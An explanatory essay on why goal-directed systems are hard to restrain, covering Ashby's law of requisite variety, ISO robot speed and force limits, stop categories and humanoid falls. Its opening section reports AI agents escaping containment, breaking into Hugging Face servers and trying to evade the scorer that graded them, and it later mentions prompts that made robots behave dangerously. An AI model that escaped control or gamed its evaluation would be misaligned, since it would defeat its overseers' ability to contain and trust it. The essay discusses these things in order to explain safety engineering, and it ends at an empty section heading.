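# Why goal-directed systems are hard to control: the trade-off between freedom of action and safe restraint

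## What restraint costs a system that pursues goals

Machines that act by themselves need some means of restraint, such as a guard on a saw or a stop button beside a conveyor belt. Choosing one is fairly easy for a machine that only repeats a motion. A welding arm that plays back a stored path makes the same movements whether or not a car door is in front of it, so the designer can trace the path, see everything the arm could hit, and fence off the area.

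The designer of a goal-directed system has no such path to trace. The system chooses actions by how well it predicts they will bring about some outcome, and it tries another route when one is blocked. A navigation program does this when a road closes, and so does an AI model repairing a faulty program when it edits files and reruns the tests until they pass. A goal-directed system that acts on its surroundings, through motors or software tools, is usually called an agent.

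The designer of an agent specifies a goal and a way to score progress towards it, and the system searches for actions that achieve it. That search covers far more possibilities than anyone could check. A robot that makes twenty moves in a row, choosing from ten options each time, has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Most are useless, but some reach the goal in ways the designer never thought of, and the score doesn't distinguish the clever ones from the ones the designer would have forbidden.

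The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw this early on in programs that played checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described how these programs scored each position by factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, then paused between games to work out which weighting of the factors best matched the games won. After ten to twenty hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts a much larger surprise from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could attack computer systems. Some twelve hundred agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and seven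 hundred of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Among other things, they were trying to evade the automated scorer that graded them.

### Limits, overrides and stops

A restraint is any means of keeping a system from harmful action, and there are three kinds. A limit, such as a speed cap, a fence or a missing permission, restricts in advance what the system can do. An override replaces the system's chosen action with another while the system runs, as when a driving instructor grabs the wheel. Either a person or a second controller can perform an override. A stop ends the system's activity, either at the machine or from a distance. A stop that also switches the system off is a shutdown.

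Most limits on AI agents are in the harness, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions and holds its accounts and permissions. The guiding rule is least privilege, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as giving an agent the minimum capabilities its current task needs and adjusting them as the task changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule separately to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient and amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent.

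Stopping a system raises a further problem, because it has to end up in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it without harm resulting. A delivery robot parked in its bay is in a safe state, but an aircraft at cruising height or a software agent halfway through moving a customer database is not. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules seldom settle what counts as a safe state.

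Even when the machinery works, a stop can also go wrong in two opposite ways, which Perez illustrates with the stop button on an escalator. A missed stop is a failure to stop when one should. In February 2026, a man fell and got caught at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason is a false stop, and the jolt can injure someone if the escalator is full of people.

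### The trade-off, stated exactly

Call everything the system is able and permitted to do at a given moment its action set, A. Each action *a* has a value *v(a)*, meaning how much good it does for the operator, and a worst harm *h(a)*. The best result the system can reach is the largest *v(a)* in A, and the worst harm it can do is the largest *h(a)*. Now remove some actions, so that a smaller set B remains. Every action in B was already in A, and the largest number in part of a list cannot exceed the largest in the whole list. So:

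- max *v* over B ≤ max *v* over A
- max *h* over B ≤ max *h* over A

Removing some of a system's possible actions can never improve the best result it can achieve or increase the worst harm it can cause. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers for a hospital delivery robot that has four possible actions.

| Action | Value | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the bay | 0 | 0 |
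| Drive at walking pace | 6 | 1 |
| Drive fast along the corridor | 9 | 4 |
| Drive fast through a crowd | 10 | 9 |

Without restraint, the robot's best value is 10 and its worst harm is 9. Forbidding any action with a harm above 4 rules out only the dash through the crowd, which lowers the best value by 1 and the worst harm by 5. A cap at 1 also rules out the fast corridor run and lowers both by a further 3. A cap at 0 keeps the robot in its bay, giving up the remaining 6 units of value to remove the last unit of harm. People who work on AI safety call this lost performance a safety tax. A blanket cap at 1 reduces the best value from 10 to 6, so the tax is 4.

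Removing actions never raises either maximum, but it may leave both unchanged, as removing walking pace alone does. The argument also concerns only the worst harm the system *can* do, which may differ from the harm it actually does. Suppose the robot ranks actions by value minus harm. Walking pace and the fast corridor run then score 5 each, going through the crowd scores 1 and waiting scores 0. If a designer removes walking pace and the corridor run, the robot goes through the crowd, because 1 beats 0. The worst possible harm is still 9, but the robot now takes the action with that harm.

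The removal also has to last. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for limits because an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, however well it reasons, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. That seems right for the credential itself. But if the agent can obtain another credential with the same powers, the action is available again, and a goal-directed system may have reason to obtain one if the action was useful.

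The robot loses most of the value it gives up under the cap because the cap ignores whether the corridor is empty. The harm of 4 for driving fast along the corridor is the worst case over everything the corridor might contain. Suppose that in an empty corridor the robot can do no more than dent a wall, for a harm of 1. A restraint that took this into account could allow the fast run when nobody is there and require walking pace otherwise, while keeping the cap at 1. If the corridor is empty on a share *p* of trips, the average value is 6 + 3*p*. If it is empty on four trips in five, the average is 8.4, which recovers 2.4 of the 4 lost units. One unit can't be recovered even if the corridor is always empty, because the crowd makes the shortcut dangerous.

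The drawback is that the guarantee now depends on a sensor. If the sensor misses a person, the worst harm returns to 4. If it reports a person who isn't there, the robot moves slowly along an empty corridor, and one false alarm in every ten empty trips lowers the average from 8.4 to 8.16. A mechanical governor that holds the motor to walking pace avoids both errors because it doesn't rely on detecting people.

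Designers of software agents face much the same choice. *SkillScope* (2026) presents a tool that examines "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. Some skills do more than the task needs, such as sending a report to an outside messaging service when the user only asked for the report. Deleting that action may break the code around it, and a later user may want the report sent. The tool instead puts the action behind a condition, so that the agent runs it only when the task calls for it. This requires a judgment about what each task calls for. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the tool missed 35 of 507 cases of overreach and wrongly flagged 33 of 230 legitimate actions. These are good results for a research tool, but users would notice if a seventh of legitimate actions were wrongly flagged.

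An average can hide differences between agents. *SkillGuard* (2026), which tests another permission system for skills, reports that task success fell by 6.5% on average. The whole drop came from Codex, and Gemini CLI and Claude Code did no worse. The choice of measure also matters. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can easily score better on avoiding excess authority by doing less and refusing more. The paper counts a run as a success only if the agent both finishes the task and stays within its authority.

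### What a restrainer has to tell apart

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general answer to how much a restrainer must be able to distinguish. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes a game played on a table of letters between D, a source of disturbance, and R, a regulator. D picks a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to get an *a*.

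| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R always plays β, the outcomes are *a*, *c* and *b*, which are as varied as D's moves, so R controls nothing. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, each outcome can appear in at most *c* rows of a table with *c* columns. With *r* rows, R therefore cannot hold the results to fewer than *r/c* different outcomes. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of D's moves minus the variety of R's. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "variety can destroy variety".

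The condition about columns matters for restraints because when one response gives a good outcome against many disturbances, R need not look at which one occurs. In another of Ashby's tables, D has five moves and a single column gives *a* against four of them, so R can play that column without looking as long as D never makes the fifth move. Ashby compares this kind of defence to a tortoise's shell, which protects against both bites and blows. His opposite example is a fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent's every move.

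A speed cap works like a shell because it gives the same protection in every situation. If the operator only wants to keep harm at or below 1, a cap at walking pace is enough in every corridor, and Ashby's law doesn't rule it out. The law becomes a constraint when the operator also wants quick deliveries, because an empty corridor and a full one then call for different responses and the restrainer has to tell them apart. It doesn't need to tell three people from forty if both call for walking pace. The demand on the restrainer depends on how many situations call for different responses. A robot in a corridor may face only two, but an agent with access to a company's email and bank account faces a very large number, and no one has a list of them.

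In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count requisite variety among its conditions. For them, requisite variety covers brute force, how often a controller can intervene, and whether its decisions use the power it has. By their definition, a hospital that leaves its robot parked has restrained the robot but still lacks control of its deliveries. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits. A point-in-time audit happens only once, while the fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application of the law and doesn't claim a proof, which is about as much as the law can support here, since nobody has counted the possible disturbances and responses.

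Permissions can now be more specific. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, companies have mostly granted them by role because nobody could give a human employee new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out new permissions each time. In Ashby's terms, this gives the restrainer many more responses. The restrainer still has to judge the situation correctly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

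### Turing and Wiener on the off switch

The worry that restraint might fail against a capable machine is about as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel humbled as a species. In another talk from about the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that machines could improve their thinking by conversing with each other and would soon surpass us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Historians still disagree about how much irony he intended.

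Wiener's version is more useful to an engineer because he explained where the off switch would fail. A machine may work through its data faster than people can follow, and then "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they get no feedback about their body's position. In his other example, which does not depend on speed, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but he didn't have the information he needed to know that he should. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into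 it is the one we really want.

He also stated the trade-off itself, using slavery as an analogy. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The analogy proves less than the action-set argument, but it covers a possibility that argument omits: the system under restraint may be clever enough to get around whoever restrains it.

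### Whether good brakes let a system go faster

Many people who build restraints would deny that their products reduce performance. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, calling security both "the accelerant and the safety net" for new technology. The same idea is an old one in transport, where good brakes let a vehicle go faster. Perez notes that when the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893, the stated purpose was to let the engineer control the train's speed.

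This is compatible with the action-set argument, because that argument holds the harm figures fixed and a brake changes them. Suppose the delivery robot could always halt before touching anyone who stepped out. Driving fast along the corridor would then carry a worst harm of 1 instead of 4, so the operator could permit it under the cap of 1, and the best value available to the robot would rise from 6 to 9.

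Restraint and performance can also rise together because real systems rarely do as well as their action sets allow. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* compares a base model with one trained to use no more authority than its task needs, under the same rules and prompt. The trained model's rate of finishing tasks within its authority was 34.12 percentage points higher, and its ordinary task success was higher too. The test interface was much like the one used in training, so the result may not carry over to other interfaces.

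People in the industry share Wiener's doubt about brakes. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews that Kurtz is right about brakes and speed, but that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He said the hard part with agents is knowing which one to stop, and knowing it in time. The robot's better figure of 1 assumes that something notices the person, that the brake acts soon enough, and that the robot does nothing to keep the brake from working. If any of these assumptions fails, an operator who allowed fast driving because of the brake is worse off than one who kept the robot at walking pace.

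## Limits on speed, force and reach

A fence is the simplest physical limit on a robot. It keeps people away from the robot, which is bolted to the floor inside. A fence also works for a goal-directed arm, but it has to enclose more space than a fence around an arm that repeats a stored path, because an arm that plans its own movements could go anywhere within its reach. An arm 1.3 m long that only swings through a quarter circle sweeps about 1.3 square metres. If it could swing through the full circle, the fence would have to enclose about 5.3 square metres.

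Most fences need an opening for parts or people, often guarded by a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks a beam. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before a hand reaches it. The trade site Motion and Mechatronics gives the formula for this distance from ISO 13855:2024, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The distance is the speed of the approaching hand or body times the machine's stopping time, plus allowances for things like reaching past the curtain. For a hand moving at 2 m/s and a machine that stops in 0.2 s, the curtain needs to be 0.4 m away, plus any allowances.

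A robot behind a fence can run at full speed, but it cannot work alongside people, and it has to stop whenever someone goes in to clear a jam or change a tool. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) cite studies in which collaboration between people and robots cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people working without robots.

### Keeping a safe distance

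Robots that share space with people need other limits. ISO published a technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed part of that specification. Two of the specification's methods let a robot keep working under its own control near people. Speed and separation monitoring ensures that the robot can stop before it touches anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the level that hurts.

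Under the first method, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot must slow down or stop if anyone comes closer than the protective distance. To work out that distance, designers assume that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it has come to rest:

S = v_h(T_r + T_b) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_b + M

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time and T_b is the robot's braking time. The first term is how far the person walks during reaction and braking, the second is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance at constant deceleration. M is a margin for sensor error and for how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

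The table shows this calculation for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and margins of 0.2 m. The robot takes 0.4 s to stop from 1.5 m/s, so at the same deceleration it takes 0.8 s to stop from 3 m/s.

| | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.30 m | 1.20 m |
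| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.45 m | 3.14 m |

Doubling the robot's speed more than doubles the distance it must keep from a person. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and the person also has twice as long to walk toward the robot while it brakes.

A controller can also use the formula in reverse, measuring the distance and working out the fastest permitted speed. With the same numbers, the robot can move at about 2 m/s when a person is 2 m away, 0.97 m/s at 1 m, and only 0.25 m/s at half a metre. At 0.36 m it has to stop. A robot that hands parts to someone at a shared bench would spend much of its time stopped or barely moving.

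Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured this loss in simulation. Their robot arm picked up and put down objects in a loop for 15,000 seconds while the recorded movements of a real person played back around it. Under the standard speed rule, the arm ran at an average of 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 loops. With a controller that could steer around the person, it finished 994. The comparison overstates the gain from better control, because the faster arm strayed far from its path and might have hit a wall or another machine in a real factory. The loss in a factory would also depend on how often people come near the robot.

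The standard rule keeps robots slow partly because it assumes the person will keep approaching at a constant speed. Parma and colleagues instead estimate the person's acceleration and predict, 500 times a second, how small the gap between person and robot would get during an emergency stop. If the person is already slowing down, the robot can keep moving. They also built a version that lets the robot leave its planned path only within a set tolerance, and its average path error was 63% lower than that of the version that steered freely. Both versions need a good estimate of the person's acceleration, which is harder to obtain than a distance. Parma and colleagues rely on the safety margin to cover errors in that estimate.

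### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting starts from a different question, namely how fast the robot can be moving when it hits someone without hurting them. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit as follows:

1. A robot of effective mass m_R moving at speed v hits a body part of effective mass m_H that is at rest. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
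2. At that moment the tissue is under the greatest force. The kinetic energy that has gone into compressing it is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass of the pair.
3. A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the maximum speed, v = F/√(μk).

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each part of the body. For the chest, the maximum force is 140 N, the stiffness is 25 N/mm and the effective mass is 40 kg. The specification allows at least twice the force when contact lasts less than half a second, because tissue tolerates a brief knock better than steady pressure. The resulting speed limits are:

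| Robot's effective mass | Reduced mass μ | Limit at 140 N | Limit at 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 4.4 kg | 0.42 m/s | 0.84 m/s |
| 10 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.31 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 20 kg | 13.3 kg | 0.24 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 40 kg | 20.0 kg | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 200 kg | 33.3 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A heavier robot has to move more slowly, but the effect levels off. The speed allowed under the 140 N force limit never falls below 0.14 m/s, however heavy the robot is, because the reduced mass of the robot and chest can't exceed the chest's 40 kg. But Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot carries far more energy than the tissue absorbs, and the rest can push the person along after the impact.

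The speed limit also depends on the payload, because the specification takes the robot's effective mass to be half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts counts as 10 kg when empty and 20 kg when it holds a 10 kg load, which lowers its speed limit for chest contact at 140 N from 0.31 to 0.24 m/s. According to Zanella and colleagues, experiments have shown that this rule for effective mass is often too cautious but misses real hazards in some arm positions.

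The designer also has to decide which body parts the robot might hit. For the 10 kg robot, the steady-contact values allow 0.68 m/s against a hand but only 0.14 m/s against a face. The hand's limit is higher because a hand is light and moves when struck. If the hand is flat on a table, it can't move, so the robot's full mass replaces μ in the formula and the limit drops to 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification doesn't explicitly model trapped body parts, and recommend the stricter calculation wherever trapping is possible.

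The force values come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The values mark the start of pain, so a robot that exceeds them slightly won't necessarily injure anyone. But they assume a certain contact area, and a robot that stays within them can still be dangerous if its gripper holds a sharp tool, which concentrates the same force on a much smaller spot. This is one reason the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 applies the word "collaborative" only to a whole application and no longer to a robot.

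### Choosing between the two methods

Force limiting allows a robot to move faster than separation monitoring does when people are close, but not when they are far away. With the numbers above, the 10 kg robot under the 280 N chest limit can move at 0.63 m/s at any distance from a person. The separation formula allows that speed only when the person is at least 0.74 m away, and allows higher speeds at greater distances. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe earlier work that combines the two methods to make robots more productive.

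Many workplaces use a cruder method. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports that operators typically fix a robot's speed at whatever is safe for the worst collision possible at that workplace, which makes every cycle longer. The hospital robot lost 4 of its 10 units of value to the same kind of blanket cap. Reducing the speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.31 m/s raises the travel time for a one-metre movement from 0.7 s to 3.2 s, ignoring acceleration and deceleration.

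Designers can recover some of this speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision tests on robots with a soft covering that triggers an emergency stop when something presses on it. In a trapping test, the covered robot could safely move at 0.45 m/s, while the specification's formula allowed only 0.13 m/s. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use software to control the motors so that the arm yields to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the speed the formula permits. This effect is lost if the controller fails, whereas a soft covering still cushions a blow if its sensor fails.

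### Limits on place

Drones and vehicles have to travel to do their jobs, so their usual restraint is a geofence rather than a fence or a bolted base. A geofence is a boundary on a map that the machine's software checks against its estimated position. The software may refuse a route that crosses the boundary, or make the machine turn back, hover or pull over when it gets too close.

The boundary needs a margin for the same reasons as the protective distance. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 7.5 m before it reacts and another 22.5 m while it brakes. If its position estimate could be wrong by 5 m, the margin has to be 35 m. At 10 m/s, 20 m is enough. A margin of this size hardly matters in a large field, but a drone that inspects buildings next to an airport might lose much of its working area.

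A goal-directed machine also tests a geofence more than a wandering one would. If the shortest route crosses a forbidden zone, the shortest permitted route usually runs along the zone's edge, so a planner that minimizes distance will keep sending the drone where a small position error matters most. Unlike a physical fence, a geofence works only while the machine can determine its position, so someone can defeat it by jamming or faking the machine's satellite signal.

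Robots that walk around factories face a similar problem. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a proposal for a new standard, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and that self-balancing industrial robots had no safety standard of their own. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics argues that fences and light curtains are impractical for such machines, and that safety systems that always assume the worst keep them from doing useful work. His company would gain if factories switched to more elaborate safety systems, but the simulated arm that ran at 15% of its planned speed gives some support to his point about assuming the worst.

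### Guards that workers disable

A limit that slows work down gives people a reason to remove it. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them workplace-safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. Permanent bypassing also endangers people who don't know the safeguard is out of action.

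Workers bypass safeguards mostly for practical reasons. When asked which tasks most often lead to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, and about half named setting up and repairing machines. In these jobs workers often need to see the machine move, and a guard that stops it whenever someone opens a door gets in the way. Movable guards such as these doors had the highest reported rate of bypassing, with 45.4% of respondents saying that workers bypass them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a nuisance.

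Just over half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that safeguards were being bypassed. In companies that tolerated this, workers had bypassed safeguards on an estimated 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents from these companies were also about twice as likely to report a resulting accident (36.8% against 17.9%). Some of this difference may come from company size, since small companies both tolerate bypassing more and do more of it. Stefan Otto, who works on machine safety for the insurers, concludes in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2022) that managers are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to tamper with.

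These estimates come from people who chose to answer a survey that the insurers advertised at trade fairs and on social media, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the problem seems persistent. An earlier study, which DGUV summarises, drew on about 1,000 experts and found bypassed safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. That study focused on metalworking, and the newer survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, although most respondents thought bypassing had become less common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks, attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassing safeguards.

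The strictest limit on paper may therefore not be the safest in use. A guard that stops the machine whenever it is opened gives complete protection until a worker tapes down its switch, and then none. A special mode that lets the machine move slowly while someone looks for a fault permits slightly more harm, but it removes the main reason to tape down the switch. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 newly requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which pushes them in this direction.

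### Limits that exist only as instructions

Robots that run on AI models can also be limited by telling the model what not to do. An instruction to drive slowly leaves the fast actions in the action set A and relies on the model not to choose them, whereas a motor that can't exceed walking pace removes them from A. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports that he and his colleagues got AI-controlled robots to behave dangerously with text prompts alone, and he argues for physical limits that hold even when the model is wrong.

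A separate program can also enforce a limit by checking each command before it reaches the motors, much as permissions restrict a software agent. This safeguard is weaker than a motor that can't go fast, because someone could change the program, but persuading the model isn't enough to get a forbidden command past the check.

Instructions remain attractive because they can cover things that hardware can't. Mechanical parts can limit a motor's speed and an arm's reach, but they can't ensure that a robot brings a patient the right medicine. The hospital robot could deliver the wrong drug even if it stayed at walking pace and kept its distance from everyone in the corridor.

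## Stopping a machine that is already moving

A hospital robot carrying the wrong drug may stay within every limit on speed, force and location, so someone has to stop it. This is simple because the robot can reach a safe state from almost anywhere in the building. It rolls to a halt within a short distance and stays upright while a nurse removes the drug. The few exceptions include ramps, where it needs a brake, and fire exit doorways, where it is a hazard even when it is still.

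A machine's state includes its position, speed, load and surroundings. A state is stoppable if the stop procedure leads from it to a safe state without harming anyone on the way. That depends on the procedure as well as the machine. Cutting power to the rotors of a drone 50 m up makes it crash, but the same state may be stoppable if the procedure is to land the drone.

### Three ways to stop a machine

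IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. According to Perez, the choice among them depends on what kind of stop a system can withstand.

| Category | What happens | Where it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The machine comes to rest quickly without power | The machine needs power to slow down or stay up |
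| 1 | The machine brakes, then power goes off | Heavy or fast parts would otherwise coast | The braking system is faulty, or the machine needs power to stay at rest |
| 2 | The machine brakes and keeps its power | The machine must hold something or restart soon | The power fails later, or a fault makes the machine move |

Cutting power immediately relies on the fewest working parts, so it is the best way to stop a machine whenever it leaves the machine in a safe state. Industrial arms usually have springs that close the brakes when the power goes off, so an arm bolted to the floor can stop this way from nearly any position, even if its controller has failed.

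Suppose a large saw blade coasts for 30 seconds without power, but its motor can brake it in 2 seconds. If the power is cut immediately, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could start 48 m away and reach the blade before it stops. With braking, that distance falls to 3.2 m. Braking before cutting the power is therefore better here, provided the brake works. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not the blade has slowed.

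A robot that holds a pane of glass with suction cups is better off with the power left on, because it would drop the glass without power. But a powered machine can start moving again if something goes wrong, and the standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

A machine that needs power to stay at rest is safe only while the power lasts. Perez recounts how an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire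 killed 47 people.

### A robot that needs power to stand

Even when a humanoid robot is standing still, its motors constantly make small corrections to keep its weight over its feet. If someone cuts the power, the joints go slack and the robot collapses. Suddenly braking the joints also makes it fall. According to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, the page of a German university project on humanoid safety, the braked robot becomes a standing pendulum and falls over uncontrollably.

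We can roughly estimate how dangerous this is by treating the locked robot as a uniform rigid bar of height H = 1.8 m and mass m = 68 kg (about 150 pounds, the example weight Nathan Bivans gives in Machine Design).

1. The centre of mass starts 0.9 m above the floor, so the fall releases mgH/2, or about 600 J.
2. A bar turning about its foot at a rate ω has kinetic energy mH²ω²/6. Setting this equal to mgH/2 gives ω² = 3g/H.
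3. The head moves at ωH = √(3gH), so it hits the floor at about 7.3 m/s.

If the bar starts at rest with a lean of 3 degrees, it takes about 1.5 seconds to fall. The 10 kg robot arm puts about 1.6 J into the tissue when it hits a chest at its speed limit for brief contact there. Only part of the humanoid's 600 J would go into a person it fell on, but even 1% would be nearly four times as much.

A walking humanoid can't stop instantly, even with full power. Its centre of mass keeps moving forward, and the robot comes to rest only if a foot lands the right distance ahead, at a place engineers call the capture point. If the foot lands too close, the robot topples forward over it, and if it lands too far away, the robot tips back. In the simplest model, which treats the foot as a point and keeps the centre of mass at a constant height h, the capture point is v√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass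 when the robot is moving at speed v.

A walking robot's capture point is where it must step to come to a stop. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, the capture point is 0.30 m ahead at 1 m/s, which is an ordinary step. At 3 m/s it is 0.91 m ahead, probably too far for one step, so the robot needs several steps to slow down. Cutting the power at either speed prevents the robot from taking the steps it needs. Bivans says a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, can leave a walking humanoid more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

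An alternative to cutting power immediately is a category 1 stop, in which the robot takes any steps it needs, kneels or lowers itself to the floor, and only then loses power. This reduces the danger even if something fails halfway down, because the energy of a fall is proportional to the height of the centre of mass. But the motors, balance sensors and controller have to keep working for the whole descent, and a fault in one of them may be the reason someone pressed the stop button. A second controller with its own battery could take over, but it would have to find a way down from every position the robot might be in, including halfway up a staircase with a box in its arms, where there may be nowhere to kneel.

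People can also stay out of the robot's way. If a standing robot falls as the rigid bar does, its head lands 1.8 m from its feet, and a person walking towards it covers another 2.3 m during the fall. They therefore have to be at least 4.1 m apart, compared with 1.45 m for the robot arm moving at 1.5 m/s. A humanoid can hardly work alongside people who have to stay that far away.

Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told a trade show that the industry lacked even the "easy big red button" (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also said that no humanoid was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. Keeping a safe distance works for wheeled warehouse robots but is harder for humanoids, because customers buy them to pick things up.

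Bivans wants robots to slow down, change route or pause before an emergency stop becomes necessary. This should make emergency stops rarer, but a robot whose battery dies has no time to do any of these things. A humanoid torso on a wide wheeled base would stay upright without power, but it couldn't climb stairs.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

Like ISO 10218, two other safety standards leave a gap for these robots. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and the one for service robots doesn't address industrial sites. To fill the gap, ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will apply to robots that need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including machines on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, with or without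 arms.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access, so it does not apply to humanoids in homes or shops. It also leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously, and the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, a stage at which the committee's members comment on the text. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, described the project in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish in about May 2028, which she called a fast schedule for a standard.

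ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) describes how to measure how well legged robots walk, but it isn't intended for checking safety. So for the next year or two, manufacturers may have a standard walking test but no finished standard for what should happen when a robot loses its balance.

### Shutting down a plant in the right order

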